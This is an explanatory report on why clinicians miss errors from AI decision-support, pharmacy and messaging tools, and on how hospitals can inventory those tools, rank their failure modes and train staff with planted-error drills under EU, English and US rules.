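# Training clinical teams to check AI advice and handle AI errors in decision support and medication management

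## Why clinicians miss AI errors

Clinical decision support is software that uses fixed rules or artificial intelligence (AI) to give clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. It suggests diagnoses, marks suspicious areas on scans, proposes doses and flags possible prescription errors. It is sometimes wrong, and hospitals, clinics and pharmacies rely on their staff to notice. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's role as changing from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output and "the final filter", but warns that people do not always review effectively or consistently. Researchers first described this problem in aviation and later found it in medicine.

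### How decision support goes wrong

The simplest systems apply rules that people have written. If the record lists a penicillin allergy and a doctor orders amoxicillin, the software shows a warning, and a pharmacist can read the rule to see why. A rule can still misfire because it uses only the facts entered in the record, but the more familiar problem is the number of warnings. Staff who have closed dozens of pointless warnings start closing them by reflex, which clinicians call alert fatigue.

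Machine-learning systems have no such rule for a clinician to read. Developers train them on past records or images, and the software then gives each new patient a score, such as a probability of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The score is reliable only if the new patients resemble the old ones. When they do not, as *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) points out, the system may still confidently predict a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician has no cue to doubt the prediction. Such shifts occur in ordinary use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where the data had shifted enough that the threshold for flagging a case needed resetting.

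A system can also perform badly for a long time without its users noticing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before any independent evaluation. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Nurses and doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot work out the system's miss rate.

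A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces written answers, including medical advice. Its characteristic fault is hallucination, which means producing fluent statements that are false or have no source. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in Pharmacy* (2026) lists hallucination among the hazards of using LLMs in pharmacy practice. An LLM can give plausible reasons for a wrong dose, and the invented part reads as smoothly as the rest. In an exercise cited by Sánchez, clinical experts judged 56% of GPT-4's teaching summaries of 184 diseases good enough to teach from, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. Those proportions are out of date, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are much stronger.

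### Where AI enters medication use

Several people handle a medicine before it reaches a patient, and any of them can make a mistake. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from AHRQ's patient-safety website, uses the example of heparin, which prevents blood clots. Too much heparin causes bleeding, too little allows clotting, and the right dose depends on the patient's weight.

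**Prescribing.** The prescriber chooses the drug, dose, frequency and duration. Rule-based alerts have long been used at this step, and LLMs can now answer questions about drug choice and dose. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial from August 2026, considers AI agents that would help select drugs and adjust doses. It accepts supervised use in selected workflows but rejects autonomous prescribing.

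**Pharmacist review.** A pharmacist checks the order for allergies, drug interactions and whether it makes sense for this patient. Machine-learning systems now screen orders and rank them for the pharmacist's attention. In some hospitals, these systems also suppress alerts they rate as low risk, according to *When Silence Signals Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón, 2026).

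At dispensing, the drug in the container has to match the label. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (2026) reports a dispensing error rate of more than 1% in some community and hospital settings, counting wrong drugs, strengths and formulations. Image-recognition software that compares the pills with the label now exceeds 98% accuracy. At 98%, it would still misread 20 of every 1,000 bottles. The term "medication verification" covers both the pharmacist's check of the order and the check of the drug supplied.

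A nurse usually administers the drug in hospital, and the patient or a carer does at home. A report from the US National Academies found that hospital medication errors are most frequent at prescribing and administration. An AI error from an earlier step looks like any other order when it reaches the nurse, who may be the last person able to stop it.

Someone then has to monitor how the patient responds, which for heparin means repeated clotting tests. *Artificial intelligence–driven risk prediction of polypharmacy in older adults* (2026) describes how risk scores could help pharmacists choose which older patients need follow-up. A patient with a wrongly low score might get no follow-up call.

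### Automation bias and related terms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on the screen and stops considering a clot in the lung is showing this bias, even if pneumonia turns out to be correct. When the advice is wrong, the bias leads to two kinds of error.

Clinicians make a commission error when they act on wrong advice from a machine. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting.

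Clinicians make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Deciding with the machine*, a nursing paper from October 2026, describes a novice on a ward who puts off reporting a patient's slow deterioration because the system has flagged nothing. Pharmacists face the same risk when software filters their alerts. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that when most orders pass without interruption, staff may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the order is safe. Their article is an editorial with no original data, but the risk follows directly from how such filters work.

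Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A pharmacist who has seen the pill-recognition software's results match the label all morning may only glance at the next bottle.

Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means rejecting correct advice from a machine. The nursing paper also describes a nurse who dismisses the night's third sepsis alert after weeks of false ones. If that patient does have sepsis, the nurse has rejected good advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* that clinicians in real deployments have rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so patient outcomes did not change. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call under-reliance "disuse" and the acceptance of wrong advice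 "misuse".

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a pharmacist might lower a dose after confirming the software's warning about kidney function, then override a second warning because the software used an old body weight. General trust in AI leads clinicians to accept wrong advice along with right advice, and general suspicion leads them to reject both. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers stop trying to raise acceptance of AI overall and aim for trust that depends on the quality of the advice.

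### Attention and the accurate machine

The leading explanation for these errors is that clinicians' attention shifts to other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both phenomena, found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. For example, a pharmacist may have a list of orders that the software has cleared while the phone is ringing and people are queuing at the counter. Each time the pharmacist checks a cleared order and finds nothing wrong, checking the next one seems less worthwhile, so the pharmacist turns to the phone and the queue. On most days this does no harm, and it may even be a reasonable way to work. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes models in which people consult a source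 of information according to its likely value and the effort of reaching it. But when the software does clear a bad order, the pharmacist may miss it because they are no longer checking closely.

Clinicians may also miss an AI error even when they look at the information that reveals it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 report of an experiment with simulated prescriptions, discusses earlier findings of "looking-but-not-seeing". Participants in those studies opened the information that showed the machine was wrong, but still followed the machine.

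When an AI system becomes more accurate, clinicians can get used to its being right and miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Suppose a tool makes an error in 5% of orders and pharmacists catch 80% of those errors, so 1 order in 100 goes out wrong. A new version errs in only 3% of orders, but the pharmacists have come to trust it and catch only half of the errors. Now 1.5 orders in 100 go out wrong, and the pharmacy is less safe than before. If the new version had erred in 1% of orders, the same decline in checking would have left 0.5 wrong orders in 100, an improvement. To judge whether an upgrade helps, a hospital therefore needs to know both how often the tool errs and how many of those errors its staff catch.

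The 2010 review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and the reviewers concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias.

### Two experiments with mammograms

The best-known medical demonstration is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong.

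| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists with different levels of experience performed almost equally well when the AI's advice was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced misread four cases in five, and the most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, misread more than half. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow advice that overstated a finding, which can lead to further tests for a healthy woman.

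These percentages do not carry over to a real clinic because the AI was simulated and nobody's care depended on the readings. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez considers far above the rate of systems in clinical use. A tool that errs so often gives its users more chances to become wary than one that errs once a week. The figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have scored the 12 mammograms with no advice. The most experienced group also had only five members.

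*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included two of the things missing from earlier evidence, a commercial AI product and an unaided reading of the same images. Ten NHS breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with the AI, while cameras tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. For those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. This is a nearly pure example of an omission error, because the software marked nothing and experienced readers overlooked cancers they had been able to find.

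The readers' gaze changed much less than their results. They made 0.44 fixations a second on the missed cancers, down from 0.47. That small a change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in their results, and it fits the idea that people can look at something without taking it in.

The readers did better with the AI on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked as suspicious, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such image, on which the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this image unaided, and two did so with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them, which would mean they were still relying on the AI and this time it helped. The study's weaknesses are that it had only ten readers, the AI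 was wrong by design on 28 of the 60 cases, and the AI-assisted reading always came second.

It is unclear how well experience protects clinicians from AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they read without the AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Together with the two mammography studies, this suggests that experience helps most when the AI adds a false mark, which an expert can inspect and dismiss, and less when it misses an abnormality. Hospitals would therefore be unwise to excuse senior staff from training.

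Wrong advice can also mislead clinicians when it is attributed to a human expert. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell to a similar extent under both labels.

### The evidence in 2026

Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, weighs these findings against the benefits of AI. In a Swedish trial that randomised more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading raised breast-cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of examinations that found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The evidence of harm comes from much smaller or weaker studies, such as the two with mammograms. Sánchez adds that researchers usually design trials to detect benefit and seldom to detect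 harm, which may partly explain the imbalance. The review is also limited because one author chose the studies and its main findings rest on nine of them. Research in working clinics remains scarce. Only two of the 45 experiments and deployments that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings.

Open-ended diagnosis gave a different result from image reading. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The lack of a clear gain from using it looks more like under-reliance than automation bias, though the trial did not measure the cause.

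Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check AI advice may explain the contrast. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but a physician cannot easily tell whether a written diagnosis is right without redoing much of the reasoning. No trial has tested this explanation. If it is right, staff who use LLMs for diagnosis or prescribing have a harder job checking the output than staff who review marked images, and they need different training.

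## Deciding who to train, on which tools and how often

A hospital should build its training around the AI errors most likely to go unnoticed by staff and harm a patient. To find them, it needs to list the AI tools in use, describe how each one can fail, and make a realistic estimate of how often the people who check the tool would notice a failure.

### Listing every tool

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend requiring staff to register every clinical AI tool in a single searchable inventory. Their white paper draws on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators. Each entry gives the tool's purpose, intended users, conditions of use and accountable person. A tool also needs one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the software. Bought tools need both owners too, and some health systems give the technical role to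 someone in the IT department.

Few hospitals seem to have such a list. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had an AI steering committee, but only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI running in clinical areas. Some of the others may keep a list by hand, but it goes out of date when a supplier adds a feature.

Purchasing records are the easiest place to start, but they leave out AI features that suppliers add to software the hospital already owns. The main example is the health record system. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, and some of these tools are part of record systems such as Epic. A doctor may see only a button that offers a draft reply. The planner should ask the supplier of every clinical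 system which functions use AI and which of those are switched on.

Purchasing records also miss the tools that staff use unofficially, such as a public chatbot on a nurse's own phone. Staff are unlikely to admit this if they expect a reprimand. An anonymous survey may reveal it, and so may asking a few people on each ward to show how they look up a dose they are unsure of. If they use a chatbot, the hospital can provide an approved tool, forbid the practice or train people to check the chatbot's answers. It also has to find out whether staff are typing in patient details, which may break privacy law.

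For each tool, the planner then writes down:

- what it does
- how it can fail
- how bad the harm would be
- how easily a person could notice
- who should check.

The first answer, about what the tool does, has to be specific. "Proposes a starting dose of vancomycin from weight and kidney function" is more useful to a trainer than "supports prescribing", because it shows that an old weight or a missing kidney test could lead to a wrong dose.

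Vendors can help with the second answer. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), guidance from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, advises hospitals to ask vendors for a tool's known risks, biases and limitations. The staff who use the tool will know of others. The list should include failures in which the tool produces nothing, such as a warning that does not appear, because people tend to think only of wrong advice.

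The last answer should be a role and a moment, such as "the dispensing pharmacist, before the bag is sealed". If the answer is "the clinical team", each member can assume a colleague has checked.

### How many errors doctors missed in AI-drafted messages

It is hard to judge how easily people would notice an error without testing them. The most useful evidence is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. They edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether each doctor's edits had removed them.

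One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, a doctor missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. One doctor corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one message with an error.

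Raj Ratwani, a human-factors researcher at MedStar Health, which helped run the study, has said that about 75% of the doctors missed a given error. That figure fits the ketoacidosis message, which only five doctors flagged. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors.

Many of the doctors who missed an error had edited the draft. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, but only seven to nine sent each faulty message exactly as the AI had written it, so at least four must have edited the message and left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of review would therefore overestimate how well its doctors check. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all the AI drafts they used, but they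 may have been shortening the text or changing its tone.

The doctors were no better at catching dangerous errors than less dangerous ones. A child with untreated ketoacidosis can die within days, yet three-quarters of the doctors missed the error in that draft reply. The draft was a plausible answer to a common complaint, and doctors had to think of a diagnosis it did not mention to see the problem. A planner should therefore score an error's severity separately from how easy it is to notice.

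The doctors' opinions would have been a poor guide. In a survey after the exercise, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Staff asked whether they would notice a mistake are likely to be similarly confident. A quick test is better, even if only five colleagues review ten outputs that include two errors the trainer has added on purpose.

The study was small, and no real patient was waiting for a reply. It also had no group of doctors who answered the same messages without AI, so it cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. The share of faulty drafts, 4 in 18, was probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers suspected that the many good drafts had made the doctors less vigilant, and this effect may be stronger when errors are rarer. In an older study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, 7% of GPT-4's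 drafts would have been unsafe if sent unedited. Current models are stronger, but their drafts still need checking. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real messages, in which AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

### Ranking the failures

The number of AI errors that reach patients depends on how often staff use the tool, how often it is wrong and how often the checker misses the error. Multiplying the three gives an estimate.

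In a hypothetical pharmacy, AI checks 1,000 orders a day and gives wrong advice on 20 of them (2%). Pharmacists miss 40% of these errors, so 8 get through. A new version halves the error rate to 1%, but the pharmacists have come to trust it and miss 70% of its 10 daily errors, so 7 still get through. If the pharmacy had kept the old version and cut the miss rate to 20%, 4 errors a day would have got through.

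Hospitals seldom know all three numbers. The software's logs should show how often people use it. A pharmacist can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of recent outputs by hand, which is more reliable than using the supplier's figure because the sample reflects local patients. A drill with planted errors gives an estimate of the miss rate, though people who know they are in a drill may check more carefully than usual.

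The count also leaves out severity. Suppose the same invented hospital has a tool that proposes chemotherapy doses for 10 patients a day, with the same 2% error rate and 40% miss rate. One error gets through about every 12 days, compared with 8 a day in the pharmacy. But a single chemotherapy overdose can kill, while most of the pharmacy's errors might be harmless, such as a tablet taken in the morning instead of the evening.

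Many safety teams already have a method that takes severity into account, called failure mode and effects analysis. They score each possible failure for harm, frequency and difficulty of noticing, then multiply the scores. Joyce and colleagues recommend assessing severity and likelihood. The third score is worth adding for AI tools because so much depends on whether a person notices the error. This invented example uses scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

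| Tool and failure | Harm | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Total | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message drafts: reassure a patient who needs urgent care | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | Doctor who sends the reply |
| Sepsis score: stays low as a patient deteriorates | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | Ward nurse |
| Public chatbot: gives a wrong dose | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Nobody assigned |
| Alert filter: hides a warning about a dangerous dose | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | Pharmacist |
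| Pill recognition: accepts the wrong strength | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Dispensing pharmacist |

The totals are only a rough guide to the order. A team could easily argue that the sepsis score deserves a 3 for difficulty, and the exact number matters less than the discussion. Someone should also look at every failure that could kill a patient, whatever its total. The alert filter, for example, comes fourth only because it rarely hides an important warning.

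Some problems on the list need a remedy other than training. Nobody is responsible for checking the chatbot's doses, so before the hospital trains anyone, it has to assign someone to check them or stop the chatbot from being used for doses. Pharmacists cannot notice a warning that the alert filter has hidden, but they can still check the order itself. If they don't have time to check every order, the hospital will have to change the filter or the workload.

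### Choosing the cases and the people

The training cases come from the top of the ranking. For the message drafts, a trainer could write a reply that treats a child's vomiting and thirst as a stomach bug, as in the simulation. For the sepsis score, the case could describe a patient whose breathing gets faster over a night shift while the score stays low. Each case should match the specific failure on the list, because a nurse who has learned to question sepsis alerts may still not notice when one is missing.

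The last column of the table shows whom to train first, which in the invented hospital means the doctors who answer patient messages and the nurses who watch for sepsis. Night staff and agency nurses also belong on the list because they do the same checks, often with fewer colleagues to ask. So do senior doctors, given how many errors experienced mammogram readers missed. The planner should also consider people who never open the tool but act on its output, such as a nurse who gives a dose that AI proposed.

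The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals also consider general AI education for all staff. This can give people a shared vocabulary and show them where to find the hospital's rules. If time and money are limited, though, a hospital would do better to train the doctors who send AI-drafted messages on a realistic case than to give everyone a general lecture.

### Legal duties in the EU and England

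Hospitals in the European Union that use AI have a legal duty to support their staff's understanding of it. The duty comes from Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since February 2025. The article originally required organisations to ensure AI literacy among staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this requirement, and organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

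Under the new wording, a hospital must take account of what its staff already know, where they will use the AI and which patients it will affect, but it does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably meet this duty with a sensible training course even if its staff kept missing errors, so compliance is poor evidence that the training works.

Article 26 will be stricter, but it covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Hospitals will have to assign oversight of such a system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. A nurse who can see that a dose is wrong but needs a doctor's permission to withhold it does not have enough authority to oversee the tool alone. Hospitals will also have to monitor the system in use, and tell workers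 and their representatives before introducing it.

The amendment left Article 26 as it was but postponed it. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including many medical devices.

Older summaries still give August 2026 and August 2027. If a system is already on the market on the relevant date, the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public hospital should check whether this exception applies to it.

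Staff need to be trained before these dates. Those who will oversee a high-risk triage tool in December 2027 need to practise during that year, and the hospital has to know by then which of its tools count as high-risk.

In England, NHS organisations that introduce health software, including AI, must follow a clinical-safety standard called DCB0160. Its 2018 version requires them to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and to keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and what the organisation is doing about each one. An NHS hospital with a good hazard log has already done much of the work of ranking failures, so the trainer should start from that log.

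### Official advice in the United States

The guidance from Joint Commission and CHAI is not legally binding. It recommends that hospitals, at a minimum, define and document how users of an AI tool will get role-specific training and access to the tool's documentation. It also recommends that hospitals decide which tools need training before they are introduced and which need it regularly. It does not specify a number of training hours or a pass mark.

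Both organisations have since added to it. CHAI (2026) released more detailed governance playbooks in May. Slides from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, list eight areas the playbooks cover, one of which is education, training and feedback. For a health centre writing its first AI policy, the slides recommend taking an inventory of current tools before drafting any rules.

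In June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for organisations, based on the guidance (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). The certification does not validate individual tools (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*), so a certified hospital still has to find out how its own tools fail.

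The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wrote *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) mainly to explain to software makers which decision support counts as a medical device. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets a law that exempts software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA believes software for urgent decisions fails this condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. It also notes that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

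Warnings about drug interactions and allergies can qualify for the exemption. The FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules for some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such a tool could reach a ward without FDA review, leaving the prescriber's check as one of the main safeguards. The guidance does not require the hospital to train that prescriber.

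A planner can still use the FDA guidance, which lists what makers of exempt software should tell users, including the intended patients, the data the software needs and the results of testing. It also recommends that the output show when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. A hospital can ask its suppliers for all of this and use it to write training cases. If a dosing tool needs a recent kidney test, for example, the trainer can write a case in which the latest result is three months old.

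US hospitals also have to check their state's laws. Joyce and colleagues describe federal oversight as fragmented and note that states are increasingly passing their own laws on AI in healthcare.

### When to train again

Neither the EU law nor the US guidance sets an interval for retraining. Yearly sessions are easy to organise, but a tool can change the week after one. A hospital should therefore retrain staff whenever an event could make their training out of date, and keep a yearly session for everyone else.

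A new model version is the most common reason. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to set up a channel for vendors to report changes that might call for an extra performance check. The technical owner listed in the inventory should receive these reports and run the top-ranked cases through the new version before staff start using it. If the tool no longer makes an error that the training relies on, the trainer needs a new case. Staff also need practice after an improvement. In the invented example, the pharmacists missed a larger share of the errors once a better version arrived. Nobody at the hospital will receive a notice when a chatbot that staff use unofficially changes, which is another reason to replace it with an approved tool.

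Medical advice can also change while the software stays the same, as with the outdated vaccination advice in the message simulation. When a guideline changes, the planner should find the tools in the inventory that advise on the subject and warn the people who check them.

Staff also need retraining when a clinic takes on a new patient group. The Joint Commission and CHAI warn that a tool developed on mostly younger, healthy patients may perform worse with older people. Before a clinic starts treating children, someone should check whether the supplier tested each tool on patients like them. If the supplier tested a dosing tool only on adults, the clinic could switch it off for children. If the clinic keeps using it for children, staff need to practice with children's cases first.

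After an incident, staff who do the same check elsewhere in the hospital should work through the case, with the patient's identity removed. Near misses can supply more cases because, as Joyce and colleagues point out, they are often more frequent than harmful events. Joyce and colleagues also suggest a simple feedback button for outputs that look wrong. Several complaints about the same kind of output should prompt a review of the training, even if no patient has been harmed. Hospitals cannot rely on patients to report errors, since most do not know that AI was used in their care.

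New staff need training before they first rely on a tool. They include agency nurses, doctors on rotation and experienced employees who move to a ward with different software. A full workshop for every arrival is rarely practical, but a new doctor can work through one or two of the top-ranked cases before getting access to the message drafts.

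## What kind of teaching changes behaviour

A trainer can warn staff that AI makes mistakes, teach them how it works, or let them use it until they see it fail. A warning takes a minute and a course can take days, but letting people experience failures takes more preparation because someone has to build a practice version of the tool and plant errors in it. The best evidence that this preparation is worthwhile comes from engineering students in Berlin who looked after a simulated spacecraft. Studies of clinicians mostly show that trained people still make mistakes when the AI is wrong.

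### Telling staff that the system makes mistakes

Warning people about AI errors can lead them to check more. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Those who learned about the errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly. Those who learned they were responsible did not, which surprised the researchers because responsibility had reduced automation bias in an earlier flight simulation. A hospital policy stating that the clinician remains responsible may therefore do little by itself to increase checking.

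Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. The warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly, but that is weaker evidence than better choices would have been. People can become more sceptical without checking more, and check more without catching more errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. A claim that a course "works" could refer to any of these, so readers need to know which one improved.

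In the aviation study *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick went further than a warning and taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. This training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction on the screen gives a trained person something to question, whereas nothing reminds them to check when the system displays nothing.

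### Letting people experience a failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning with direct experience. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature in range by itself, but sometimes a valve blocked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair.

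The students could check the aid's work by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared. These side tasks competed for their attention, much as a ringing phone does during a pharmacist's check.

On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults without the aid. On the second day, the researchers told them all that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Everyone then practised with the aid on ten faults. For half of the students, it handled all ten correctly. For the others, the "experience group", it raised no alarm for two of the ten. The researchers asked the students to write down every fault and gave them feedback every 20 minutes, so that the experience group would know about the missed alarms.

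The 100-minute test took place on the same day. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly and missed the thirteenth. It misdiagnosed the fourteenth and last fault.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first missed alarm in time | 80% | 18.2% |
| Did not notice the second missed alarm in time | 22.2% | 18.2% |
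| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

All the students had heard the warning, but most of those who had only heard it failed to notice the first missed alarm. The experience group had kept a closer watch, looking up information about 19 times a minute in the quiet periods before a fault, compared with 14 in the other group.

By the second missed alarm the two groups were nearly equal. The students who had only been warned had now seen the aid fail, and that seems to have taught them what the others had learned in practice. If hospital staff learn in the same way, the planner can have them encounter their first failure in a drill, where it harms nobody. On a ward, the failure could harm a patient, and the staff might never find out that an alert was missing and so learn nothing from it.

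Both groups were equally likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. About 17 of the 23 students in the analysis did so, although they had just worked through two missed alarms and had practised diagnosing faults on their own. Students who had missed more alarms were no more likely to accept it. The students seem to have stopped trusting the aid to raise alarms while still trusting it to explain them.

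### Each kind of failure needs its own practice

An earlier Berlin experiment, by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), used the opposite training. During practice, the aid gave false diagnoses but always raised the alarm. Bahner and colleagues report that the students afterwards checked diagnoses more thoroughly than a group that had only been warned, but did not look for problems more while the aid was silent.

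Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how 88 students responded to false diagnoses from an automated aid. All had passed a test of diagnosing faults without help, and the researchers had told them always to check the aid. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Every student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Of the students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis, 4.5% followed the final one, compared with 20.4% of the rest.

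The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Over the whole session, students who had seen it looked up 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Trust in the aid dropped sharply among the students who saw the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking after it had. This is encouraging for hospitals, because staff can regain trust in a tool without losing the habit of checking it.

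Training should include every important way a tool can fail. For example, a prescribing system may suggest doses and also warn about allergies. A pharmacist who has practised only on wrong doses may still assume that an order is safe because no allergy warning appeared. The pharmacist also needs to practise on a case in which the patient has an allergy and the system gives no warning. Bahner and colleagues likewise recommend practice on each function of the system and its possible failures.

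It is unclear how narrowly trainers need to define each kind of failure. Practice with a wrong dose of vancomycin might help a pharmacist catch a wrong dose of heparin, or it might only make them more suspicious of advice about vancomycin. The Berlin experiments compared missed alarms with false diagnoses and did not test narrower distinctions. A cautious trainer would vary the drugs and the causes of error within each kind of failure.

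Trainees also have to find out that the tool has failed, which is why the feedback in the Berlin training mattered. If nobody notices or mentions a planted error, the AI seems to have been right again, and that could increase complacency.

### How far the Berlin results can be trusted

The samples were small. In the 2008 experiment, the 80% in the warned group was about eight people, and the 18.2% in the experience group was two. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but the true benefit could be much smaller. The participants were also students who had known the system for two days and had no patients to care for.

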